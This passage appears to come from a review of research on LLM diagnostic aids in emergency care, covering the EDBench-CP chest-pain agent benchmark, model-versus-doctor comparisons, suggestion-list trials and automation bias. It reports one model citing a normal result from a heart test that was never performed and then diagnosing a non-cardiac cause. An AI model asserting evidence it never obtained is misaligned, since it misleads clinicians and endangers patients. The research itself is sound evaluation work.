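
In all of these tests, someone else had already collected the facts. But *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test, EDBench-CP, in which an agent has to request information itself. The test uses the records of 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston teaching hospital. The agent starts with the triage record and the history that the patient could have given on arrival, and must ask for everything else one step at a time.

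Each request returns the result that the hospital recorded. An electrocardiogram costs $15, a blood draw $45 and a CT angiogram $281. The angiogram, a scan of the blood vessels, can reveal both a pulmonary embolism and a torn aorta. If the hospital never did the test, the agent is told only that no result exists and is still charged. After at most 20 steps, it has to submit a primary diagnosis and any secondary ones as free text.

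Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the submissions from 1 to 5 against the discharge diagnosis. A score of 4 or 5 meant the agent had named the cause of the chest pain as its primary diagnosis. A 3 meant it had listed the cause only as a secondary diagnosis or had confused two forms of the same disease. Wu and colleagues counted a dangerous miss when the score was 1 or 2 and the patient had a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism, an aortic dissection, a collapsed lung or cardiac tamponade, in which fluid around the heart stops it from filling. To check the grader, they had an emergency physician also score 400 of the submissions. The two gave identical scores only half the time, but their dangerous-miss rates were close (27.3% for the grader and 29.5% for the physician).

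The researchers ran ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 400 of the visits. They sampled across types of diagnosis, so that 139 of the 400 patients had a time-critical condition: 88 heart attacks, 40 pulmonary embolisms, 7 dissections and 4 collapsed lungs. The table gives the results for agents that worked from text alone.

| Model | Average score (1 to 5) | Dangerous-miss rate | Median cost of tests |
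|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | 30.2% | $105 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | 24.5% | $374 |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 3.08 | 25.9% | $420 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 3.03 | 34.5% | $332 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | 35.3% | $341 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.97 | 39.6% | $328 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | 37.4% | $425 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | 40.3% | $419 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.82 | 36.0% | $389 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 2.73 | 45.3% | $326 |

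Each model missed between 34 and 63 of the 139 patients. The models did not reliably do better with extra training on medical material, or when given an image of the electrocardiogram as well as the machine's written report.

These rates are high, considering that Wu and colleagues had told every agent to rule out heart attack, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection and collapsed lung before discharge. An LLM can evidently fail to investigate dangerous conditions even when its instructions name them. But the same instructions said not to order everything and to prefer the cheapest useful test, so some of the misses may have occurred because the agents limited testing as instructed.

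### Why the most accurate model was not the safest

Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score but only the third-lowest dangerous-miss rate. The two rankings can differ because the average covers all 400 patients, 261 of whom had no time-critical condition. A program that diagnosed those 261 correctly and missed every heart attack, embolism and dissection would be right for 65% of patients, while the best of the ten models was right for only about half.

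A model can thus raise its average by doing well on less urgent cases. Qwen3.8-27B did best of all the models on patients whose chest pain never received a specific explanation, and it spent far less on tests than the others. But it spent too little in some dangerous cases. For patients with an aortic dissection or aneurysm, its median spending was $193, less than the price of a CT angiogram, so in at least half of those patients it never ordered the scan that would have shown the problem.

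Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not imply safety. This is a sound warning to hospitals, but their results do not prove that the accuracy and safety rankings really differ at the top. The gap between Qwen3.8-27B and the safest model is 8 patients out of 139, which could be chance. Further down the table, the two measures mostly agree, and the model with the lowest average score also missed the largest number of dangerous conditions.

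### How a dangerous miss happens

In the failed cases, the agents most often relied on a single test result. For example, troponin takes hours to rise after a heart attack begins, so doctors repeat the test. When the agents missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at only one troponin result when three were available.

After a negative troponin, agents also often concluded that the heart was not the problem and stopped investigating, without ordering the CT angiogram that would have shown an embolism or a dissection. They ordered the scan in 77% of the pulmonary embolism cases and got 84% of those diagnoses right, compared with 44% when they did not order it.

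In one case, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B missed an aortic dissection when given only text but found it when also given the electrocardiogram as an image. The patient was a 62-year-old man with sharp pain on the right side of his chest, and the machine's report on his electrocardiogram mentioned a possible old heart attack. With text alone, the model pursued that possibility, ordered troponin twice, requested no imaging beyond a chest X-ray and diagnosed muscular pain. With the image, it disregarded the machine's report and began to investigate a suspected pulmonary embolism. The CT angiogram it ordered for the embolism showed the dissection. Some of the Swedish patients were also diagnosed by chance, when a scan for something else revealed the tear.

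Other misses occurred even though the system had the decisive result. One dialysis patient with a heart attack had a troponin level 39 times the upper limit of normal. Kidney failure can raise troponin by itself, and Qwen3.8-27B attributed the result to that. It noted that a second, higher reading would settle the question but never requested one. Later it cited a normal result from a different heart test that nobody had done, and it diagnosed chest pain unrelated to the heart. The researchers' instructions may have contributed, because they warned against mistaking raised troponin in kidney patients for a heart attack.

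When Qwen3.8-27B received the dialysis patient's whole record at once, it made the correct diagnosis. Wu and colleagues repeated this check for all the models and found that in 45% of the failed cases, the same model failed even with the whole record. Typically, it had given one striking finding, such as signs of heart failure or an abnormal blood result, more weight than the patient's history. In the other 55%, the model could use the evidence when given it but had not gathered it. A suggestion list would prevent some of these failures, because a doctor chooses the tests, but not those in which the doctor would also have skipped the decisive test.

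Some agents got stuck. Hulu-Med-30A3, for example, kept ordering tests that the hospital had not done for that patient, most often CT angiography, and 60% of its requests returned nothing. This is partly because the evaluation can only return results for tests the original doctors ordered, whereas a working hospital would have done the angiogram.

Details with no bearing on the diagnosis can also mislead a model. The experiment on stigmatising details, described earlier, covered 221,556 comparisons between pairs of patients. According to Alexander, describing a patient as a heavy user of the emergency department switched a model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Wording the same facts neutrally did less harm. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful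 effect in this experiment. However, *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 kinds of patient description and found discriminatory shifts in triage decisions.

Neither experiment tested diagnosis. But staff sometimes take such patients less seriously too, so these are the patients who most need help from a suggestion list, and a list with the same bias would help them least.

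### Which doctors the systems beat

The two physicians o1 outperformed in Boston were specialists in internal medicine, who mostly see patients after admission, when much more information is available. Emergency physicians work from triage notes every day and might have scored higher or been quicker to list the dangerous possibilities. None of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre raised this point, though it bears directly on the headline result. The study also did not grade the emergency doctors who treated the patients.

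*Performance evaluation of large language models* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 15 junior emergency physicians, who had three to five years of experience. The physicians and models diagnosed the same 154 patients, who had been admitted with medical conditions to a hospital in Hangzhou, China, using the history, examination, test results and imaging findings. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five models, got the main diagnosis fully correct for 83.1% of patients, compared with 61.5% for the physicians.

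Much of that gap arose because the physicians' answers were vague. They often received half marks for an answer like "respiratory tract infection" when the record specified a form of tonsillitis. The physicians were completely wrong for about 11 of the 154 patients, compared with 12 for Doubao (a model from ByteDance) and 19 for Google's Gemini 2.0, even though Gemini's average score was higher than the physicians'. The models also produced fuller differentials, but the scoring had no penalty for irrelevant entries, and the paper acknowledges that this may have inflated the models' scores.

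Wu and colleagues recruited four attending emergency physicians from another Hangzhou hospital and gave them the chest-pain test. The researchers discarded 70 submissions as too hasty or too short on detail, which left 307 patients, 125 of them with a time-critical condition. The physicians missed 42 of those, a dangerous-miss rate of 33.6%. Nine of the models, run on the same 307 patients, had rates between 22.4% and 49.6%.

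The miss rates in this test are useful for comparing systems with each other, but they are a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital. The four emergency physicians missed about a third of dangerous conditions, with individual rates from 25.6 to 50.0%, but they were reading machine-translated notes from a foreign hospital through software they had never used. In the US government review discussed earlier, the miss rate for heart attack in real emergency departments was 1.5%. The test evidently makes diagnosis much harder than it is at the bedside, probably for models as well as for people.

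Comparing totals also doesn't show whether the software catches the patients a doctor misses, which is what a doctor using a suggestion list would most want to know. Of the 125 time-critical patients, the physicians missed 42 and Qwen3.8-27B missed 31. The model could have caught as few as 11 of the physicians' 42 missed patients, if all 31 of its own misses were among them, or as many as all 42, if none were.

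AI systems may often miss different conditions than doctors do. In EDBench-CP, pulmonary embolism was the easiest diagnosis for the models by a wide margin, with 75% accuracy, compared with 45 to 50% for the various kinds of heart attack. Decision2Care also did better on embolism than on heart attack, though its groups were small. Emergency departments, by contrast, miss a much smaller share of heart attacks than of most other dangerous conditions. Software that does poorly on conditions doctors usually catch could still help with the ones they miss more often. However, the records for both systems come from Boston teaching hospital admissions, and neither study was designed to test whether software and doctors miss different conditions.

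### Why the results disagree

| Study | Information supplied | What counted as success | Models | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, 76 patients | Triage record | Right diagnosis among five | 67.1% (o1) | 50.0% and 55.3% |
| Same patients | Record at admission | Right diagnosis among five | 81.6% (o1) | 69.7% and 78.9% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, 18 vignettes | Triage information | Share of cannot-miss conditions named | Median 92% (o1-preview) | Not significantly different |
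| Wei and colleagues, 154 patients | Full set of results | Main diagnosis fully correct | 83.1% (DeepSeek-V3) | 61.5% |
| Rao and colleagues, 29 vignettes | Early part of the case | Every right condition and no wrong one | Often below 20% | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, 139 time-critical patients | Only what the agent requests | Dangerous condition not missed | 55 to 76% | 66% (125 patients) |

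These numbers conflict less than they appear to, because they were measured differently. The lowest comes from the strictest scoring. The next lowest comes from agents that had to plan the investigation themselves and submit a final diagnosis, which is more than a suggestion list has to do. The highest, 92%, comes from tidy teaching cases and measures whether the model named conditions worth considering, even if the patient had none of them.

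Before admission, o1 included the right diagnosis among its five suggestions for 67 to 72% of patients, which is the closest match to using a suggestion list in an emergency department. Those figures cover both serious and harmless conditions, and they include easy cases in which doctors need no help. The success rate could be lower for conditions that doctors overlook, since atypical symptoms can mislead software as well as doctors.

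In the worked example, a list with a success rate of 85% prevented 5.1 of the 30 serious harms in 10,000 visits. It would prevent 5.5 at 92%, 4.3 at 72% (o1's rate after the emergency doctor's assessment), and 3.3 at 55% (the rate of the worst agent in the chest-pain test). Even the worst of these systems would have some value if doctors acted on its correct suggestions as often as the example assumes.

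The models in these studies are also behind the current ones. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has since replaced it several times. Rao and colleagues ran more recent models without their reasoning settings, and Wu and colleagues ran only open-weight models small enough for a single server. In both studies newer models generally did better than older ones, so today's leading systems probably miss fewer diagnoses than these figures suggest. The size of the improvement is harder to estimate for dangerous conditions. On the 18 vignettes, o1-preview explained its reasoning far better than GPT-4 but did not name significantly more cannot-miss diagnoses.

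## Do suggestions widen the range of diagnoses that clinicians consider?

In experiments with written cases, doctors who consult a suggestion list usually add one or two diagnoses to their own, and their lists include the correct diagnosis somewhat more often. Students tend to gain more than experienced doctors. Few researchers have checked whether the added diagnoses include the conditions a doctor must not miss.

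### Four measures of breadth

Researchers can count the diagnoses on a doctor's list, or check whether it includes the correct diagnosis or the cannot-miss ones. They can also check whether adding a diagnosis changed the examinations and tests that followed.

An invented case shows how these measures can give different results. A 55-year-old man with diabetes has had worsening back pain for a week, and his temperature is 37.8°C. He has a spinal abscess, a pocket of pus that can press on the spinal cord and paralyse him. An MRI scan would show it. Before seeing any suggestions, the doctor lists muscle strain, slipped disc and kidney stone. Suppose the cannot-miss diagnoses for this patient are spinal abscess, compression of the nerves at the base of the spine, and a leaking aortic aneurysm. The table shows what the doctor might do after seeing a list of suggestions.

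| What the doctor adds | Diagnoses listed | Correct one listed | Cannot-miss diagnoses listed | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | No | 0 of 3 | None |
| Spinal arthritis, shingles, fibromyalgia and scoliosis | 7 | No | 0 of 3 | None |
| Aortic aneurysm | 4 | No | 1 of 3 | Abdominal ultrasound |
| Spinal abscess, but blames the temperature on a cold | 4 | Yes | 1 of 3 | None |
| Spinal abscess | 4 | Yes | 1 of 3 | MRI |

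In the second row, the list of diagnoses more than doubles, but the patient is no safer. Only the MRI in the last row leads to treatment.

A list can also be unsafe even when it includes the correct diagnosis. If the man had only strained a muscle, the doctor's original three diagnoses would have included the right one but still left out every condition that could have paralysed or killed him.

### What doctors add after seeing a list

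Most experiments report only the length of the list and whether it contains the correct diagnosis. Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006) covered all four measures in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*. In 2002 they tested an early version of Isabel, designed for children's medicine, on 76 British paediatricians and medical students. Each participant received up to 12 short cases based on children who had come to emergency departments. Two consultants (senior specialists) had decided which diagnoses a safe work-up had to include, about two per case. The participants wrote down their diagnoses, tests and treatments, then saw Isabel's ten suggestions and could revise their answers.

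After participants saw the suggestions, their lists grew from an average of 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7, and the average number of irrelevant diagnoses rose from 0.7 to 1.4. The lists included the most likely diagnosis in 67.5% of attempts before the suggestions and 74.7% after. In 12.5% of attempts, participants added at least one diagnosis that the consultants considered essential.

Over 751 attempts, the lists of diagnoses gained 130 essential entries, about one for every six attempts. Each list grew by 1.8 entries on average, so only about one addition in ten was essential.

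The effect on safety was small. On average, participants left out at least one essential diagnosis in 5.5 of their 12 cases before seeing the suggestions and in 5.0 afterwards. For one child, the consultants required the list to include both a common cold and meningitis or encephalitis (infections around or in the brain). One participant left out meningitis and encephalitis, saw them among Isabel's suggestions and did not change his list.

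The results for tests were also mixed. Participants added an important test in 70 attempts, but in 44 they deleted one they had originally planned. They added an inappropriate test in only 7. Ramnarayan and colleagues do not explain the deletions. Perhaps the suggestions distracted participants from their original concern.

Participants left out essential diagnoses slightly more often in easy cases than in difficult ones. The consultants wrote the shortest lists, averaging 3.3 diagnoses, and tended to name the likely condition but omit other important ones. Ramnarayan and colleagues suggest that unusual cases make doctors slow down and think.

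The Isabel software probably prompted the improvements. Participants could not reread the case before revising, and every essential diagnosis they added was among Isabel's suggestions. But Isabel's manufacturer employed some of the researchers, and the doctors came from its list of registered users, who may have been unusually open to the software's advice.

### Consulting the software early or late

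The timing of a list affects how much information the software has and how open the doctor is to its suggestions. An early reminder of spinal abscess could lead the doctor to ask the man with back pain whether his legs feel weak, but a list based only on his age and complaint cannot be very specific. A later list can use the history and examination, but the doctor may never have asked about his legs.

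Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, compared the two approaches in Canada. They recruited 67 medical students, 62 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 61 practising physicians. The residents and physicians were all from internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed 16 written cases, the eight easiest and eight hardest of 36 used in an older study.

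Everyone began by reading only the patient's basic details and main complaint (for example, a 32-year-old man with double vision and difficulty swallowing) and writing a differential diagnosis. The early group consulted Isabel and revised their lists, then read the rest of the case and revised them again. The late group read the rest of the case and revised their lists, then consulted Isabel and revised them again.

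Early use added 2.3 diagnoses to the average list, and late use added 0.9. The early group removed some diagnoses after reading the full case, but still finished with longer lists than the late group (7.1 diagnoses, compared with 6.2). However, the correct diagnosis was on 30% of the late group's final lists and 25% of the early group's (95% confidence interval for the difference, 1 to 8 percentage points).

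The published results also allow a comparison that Sibbald and colleagues did not analyse. When both groups had read the full case, only the early group had used Isabel, so the late group can serve as a control at that point. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was on the list.

| Participants | Early group, after Isabel and the full case | Late group, full case but no Isabel yet | Late group, after Isabel |
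|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 24% | 13% | 26% |
| Residents | 27% | 25% | 34% |
| Practising physicians | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| All | 25% | 21% | 30% |

Early use seems to have helped students considerably but not practising physicians. The residents' lists grew without improving much. Residents in the early group finished with 1.5 more diagnoses than they started with, while those in the late group had added only 0.1 before using Isabel. Yet the correct diagnosis was on the early group's lists only 2 percentage points more often. With about 30 people in each of these subgroups, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

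There was no such control group for late use. The late group was revising its answers for the second time, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case again. Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their estimate as an upper limit on the software's effect.

The experiment also removed the main potential advantage of an early list, which is that it might prompt clinicians to ask a question or examine something they would otherwise have skipped. Every participant received the full history and examination findings, whatever diagnosis they suspected. Sibbald and colleagues cite a trial in which general practitioners diagnosed computer-simulated patients. Early suggestions raised accuracy by 6%, but suggestions given after a doctor had proposed a diagnosis did not clearly improve it.

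The two experiments' results differ partly because the tasks differed. The general practitioners had to give a diagnosis and then reconsider it, which may be harder than adding an entry to a list. Sibbald and colleagues also had everyone write a differential before using Isabel, so their results do not show what happens when doctors see suggestions before forming their own view.

In the Canadian experiment, early use produced longer lists of diagnoses, but the correct diagnosis appeared more often after late use. Hautz and colleagues cite the experiment to support early use in their Swiss trial, saying that early use produced better lists. The Swiss doctors used Isabel Pro after the examination, which is closer to what the Canadian late-use group did.

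### Why before-and-after gains can mislead

Many older experiments tested doctors before and after they used the software, without a control group. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) pooled five such studies, including the one by Ramnarayan and colleagues. Doctors and students included the correct diagnosis more often after using the software, by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.21), which is roughly equivalent to a rise from 50% to 57%.

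Nine studies in the review reported how the software affected users' lists of possible diagnoses. Six found that the lists became longer, and one found that their quality declined. In one study, users removed the correct diagnosis from their lists in about 6% of cases after consulting the software. The four studies of test ordering had conflicting results on whether the software led to more tests or better ones.

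Riches and colleagues found the improvement in accuracy encouraging but doubted that such a small benefit mattered clinically. Only three of the 36 articles in their review described software used in real time.

A before-and-after comparison can exaggerate the benefit of an LLM, as a recent trial called ALLIANCE shows. Researchers in Germany and Norway gave 82 physicians three difficult rheumatology cases. After a first attempt without help, half of the physicians used Prof. Valmed, an LLM product approved for medical use in the European Union, and the other half used their normal resources. The share of correct leading diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the LLM and by about as much, from 23.3% to 35.0%, with normal resources, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

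Physicians who used the LLM took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026). Those using the LLM had the right diagnosis among their top three in 49.2% of cases, compared with 39.2% for the others. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful improvement. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists, and none of the three cases was a typical emergency.

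### Experiments with large language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the first well-known randomised trial of an LLM as a diagnostic aid, conducted in late 2023. Fifty American physicians, only five of them emergency physicians, had an hour to complete up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

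For each case, the physicians listed their top three diagnoses and the findings for and against each. They also chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 awarded points for every part of the answer. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%.

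The trial is often relevant to arguments about whether doctors make good use of AI, but it provides little evidence on whether suggestions widen the range of diagnoses they consider. Physicians could list only three diagnoses, so a suggestion could replace an entry but not lengthen the list. The score also combined the diagnoses with the quality of the explanation and the proposed tests, so a physician who added a dangerous condition could have gained only a point or two, or had the gain cancelled by a loss elsewhere.

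GPT-4's higher score shows that giving doctors access to a capable model does not guarantee that they get its full benefit. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the requests may explain part of the gap. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own. Hospitals could avoid this problem by building a standard request into the software, but that would not help if doctors ignored the resulting list of diagnoses.

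*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring breadth. In this randomised study using published case reports from Massachusetts General Hospital, general physicians who used AMIE, a medical LLM from Google, produced more complete differential diagnoses than those who did not. This is better evidence of broader thinking than a higher score for the final diagnosis, because it reflects the range of plausible conditions that physicians listed.

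However, a more complete list of diagnoses does not necessarily make patients safer. The hospital's case reports are diagnostic puzzles, each with a definitive diagnosis confirmed by pathology. A doctor solving one knows that something unusual is probably wrong and has time to think about it. In an emergency department, a patient with a dangerous condition may look much like the previous ten, who had nothing serious. McDuff and colleagues call for more work on whether AMIE is suitable for clinical settings.

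A Korean trial, reported in *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System* (Ahn, Park and colleagues, 2025), tested people with more relevant experience. All 118 participants were doctors who had worked in an emergency department within the previous three years, and about 38% specialised in emergency medicine. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with an LLM's suggestions, or with its suggestions and the reasons for them.

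The doctors diagnosed three written cases involving flare-ups of chronic kidney disease, chronic lung disease and Crohn's disease. For each case, they gave three main diagnoses and three alternatives. Emergency medicine specialists rated how appropriate each diagnosis was from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.07 with AI and 3.99 without it. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046) and very small.

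Because the number of answers was fixed, this trial could not show whether AI made the lists longer. It did show that AI changed what was on them, since doctors who saw the suggestions agreed with the software much more often. If many doctors replace their own alternatives with the same suggestions, the range of diagnoses considered across a department could narrow, but Ahn and colleagues did not measure this. They also chose conditions that their software already covered, and flare-ups of known chronic diseases are a weak test of whether it can remind doctors of diagnoses they have overlooked.

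A meta-analysis of LLM trials, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025), also found a small benefit. Across 15 studies with a total of 498 physicians, LLM assistance improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). An update covering 42 studies up to June 2026 puts the improvement at 0.22 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). That is roughly equivalent to a rise from 50% to 60%.

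The estimate hardly changed even though the number of studies nearly tripled and LLMs improved a great deal. This fits the idea that the main limit is how doctors use the suggestions rather than how good they are. But the update probably includes most of the older studies, which could hide a larger benefit from recent models. The results also varied considerably across specialties and LLMs, so the average may not apply to emergency medicine. The meta-analysis measured accuracy, so it does not show whether doctors considered more of the conditions they must not miss.

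### What would carry over to a busy department

Suggestions helped less experienced doctors more, and this finding is the most likely to carry over. It appeared with several programs, and a simple explanation is that experienced doctors already know most of what a list would include. The finding matters in practice because residents often see emergency patients first. However, a senior doctor who discusses each case with the resident, as in the Swiss trial, may already give many of the same reminders.

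The size of the gains is much less likely to carry over from written cases to real emergency departments. Hautz and colleagues point out that a written case presents all the relevant information, so only the doctor's reasoning can go wrong. In a real department, doctors collect information piece by piece while caring for several patients and handling interruptions. They also have less reason to write down every possibility. In the Swiss trial, doctors recorded no alternative to the main diagnosis for 79% of patients with Isabel Pro and 78% without it.

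Doctors in experiments also have to look at the suggestions. In the Canadian study, looking at them took about one and a half minutes per case early on and three minutes later. A doctor who sees 20 patients in a shift would spend 30 minutes to an hour on the suggestions.

Even when doctors add a condition to their list of possible diagnoses, they may not test for it. Sibbald and colleagues mention limited resources, worries about liability and the habits of colleagues as possible reasons. Doctors in a written experiment only have to write down "spinal abscess", but testing for it in a hospital may mean arranging an urgent MRI for one of many patients with back pain.

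These experiments also suggest that the worked example in the first section was too optimistic. It assumed that the list would include 85% of overlooked conditions and that doctors would order a test for half of those, so 43% of overlooked conditions would lead to a test.

In the study by Ramnarayan and colleagues, participants initially left out the most likely diagnosis in 244 attempts. They added it in 54 of those (22%) after seeing the suggestions. Among the practising physicians in the Canadian late group, 75% of lists lacked the correct diagnosis before they used Isabel and 70% lacked it afterwards, so they added it in about 7% of the cases where it was missing.

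Using 22% instead of 43% in the worked example reduces the number of harms prevented from about 5 to 2.6 out of 30, and using 7% reduces it to 0.8. Both lower figures assume that every doctor who adds the condition also orders the right test. However, the Canadian cases included some very difficult ones, and both experiments used older software that relied on what participants typed. An LLM that reads the full record might suggest the missing condition more often, but the LLM trials described here did not report how often doctors added a diagnosis they had first overlooked.

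## When do clinicians follow wrong suggestions or ignore right ones?

Clinicians are more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when they have little experience with the task or cannot easily check the answer. They may ignore a right one when they have already settled on a diagnosis or distrust the software. Measures that reduce one of these errors can increase the other.

### Wrong entries and missing entries

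Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A doctor makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong suggestion. For example, if the software lists heart attack first for a patient with a torn aorta, the doctor might give blood thinners, which can make the bleeding worse. A doctor makes an error of omission by failing to look for a condition that the software left out. For example, a doctor who was vaguely worried about a torn aorta might stop worrying because it isn't among the software's ten suggestions.

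Omissions matter more than wrong entries in a tool meant to prevent missed conditions. A wrong entry often leads to a test whose result may expose the mistake, but a missing entry prompts no test, so the mistake may come to light only when the patient returns. Missing entries are also harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that the reader has to recognise what is absent to spot an omission.

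Clinicians can reasonably take some reassurance when the software leaves out a condition that it often lists when present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 patients with breathlessness have a pulmonary embolism, and the software lists embolism for 16 of those 20 and for 30% of the other 980. Of the 690 patients whose lists omit embolism, 4 have it, so the omission lowers the probability of embolism from 2% to about 0.6%.

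Now suppose that all 1,000 patients have unusual symptoms, and the software lists embolism for only 10 of the 20 who have it and for 10% of the 980 who don't. Of the 892 patients whose lists omit embolism, 10 have it, so the probability falls only from 2% to 1.1%. A list without embolism looks the same in either case, but it should reassure the doctor much less when the symptoms are unusual. Doctors working without software are also most likely to miss embolism in these patients.

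The opposite failure is under-reliance, in which a doctor dismisses correct advice. A doctor who misses a condition this way would also have missed it without the AI.

### Experiments from before LLMs

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Studies have also found it in clinicians. In one cited by *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultations, clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases and prescribed unnecessary drugs as a result in 10% of cases. Another study found that false alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

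The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

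A suggestion can easily change a mammogram rating, because the rating is a single judgement on a scale whose neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart. An emergency doctor also has a history, an examination and blood results to weigh against a wrong suggestion. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reported a trial that was closer to this situation. Its participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, recruited between April 2022 and January 2023. Each participant read written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

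Participants diagnosed two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. For the next six, they also saw an AI model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the X-ray the model had based its prediction on.

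| What participants saw | Change from baseline (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The harm from biased predictions was about four times the benefit from standard ones. If a hospital's software gave biased predictions for one patient in five, the two effects would cancel out (0.8 × 2.9 and 0.2 × 11.3 are both about 2.3).

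In some cases the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have alerted clinicians to the bias. Yet accuracy with biased predictions was only 2.3 percentage points higher with heatmaps than without them (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The result is compatible with a modest benefit, but heatmaps clearly did not restore the accuracy lost to biased predictions. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

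This kind of bias can also lead clinicians to miss diagnoses. Jenna Wiens, a senior author, gave the example of training data in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on such data could learn to underestimate the probability of heart failure in women, and clinicians who trusted it would miss more cases.

These were image-based models with three possible answers. An LLM can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which are easier to follow than a heatmap but may make a wrong answer more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

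### A trial with AI-trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether doctors trained to use AI can avoid being misled by an LLM's mistakes. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

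The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual resources. The control group's 22 physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The errors were serious enough to matter clinically, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. About 70% of participants in each group chose to look at the recommendations.

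Three physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the control group and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of the control group's cases and 76.1% of the other group's, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

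These averages understate the effect of each error, because half of the advice given to the second group was sound. If that group matched the control group's 90.5% on the three unaltered cases, it scored only about 62% on the altered ones, so most diagnoses were still correct when the advice was wrong. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), perhaps because the errors misled some physicians badly and others not at all.

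The Pakistani trial had no group working without AI, so it is hard to judge how much harm the wrong advice did. If a physician would have got a case wrong alone but right with correct advice, a wrong answer after wrong advice adds to the 14-point gap even though the advice changed nothing. The gap therefore combines correct answers that physicians abandoned with the missed benefit of correct advice. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring unaided accuracy, as did a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In the simulated study, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below baseline, so it evidently does real harm.

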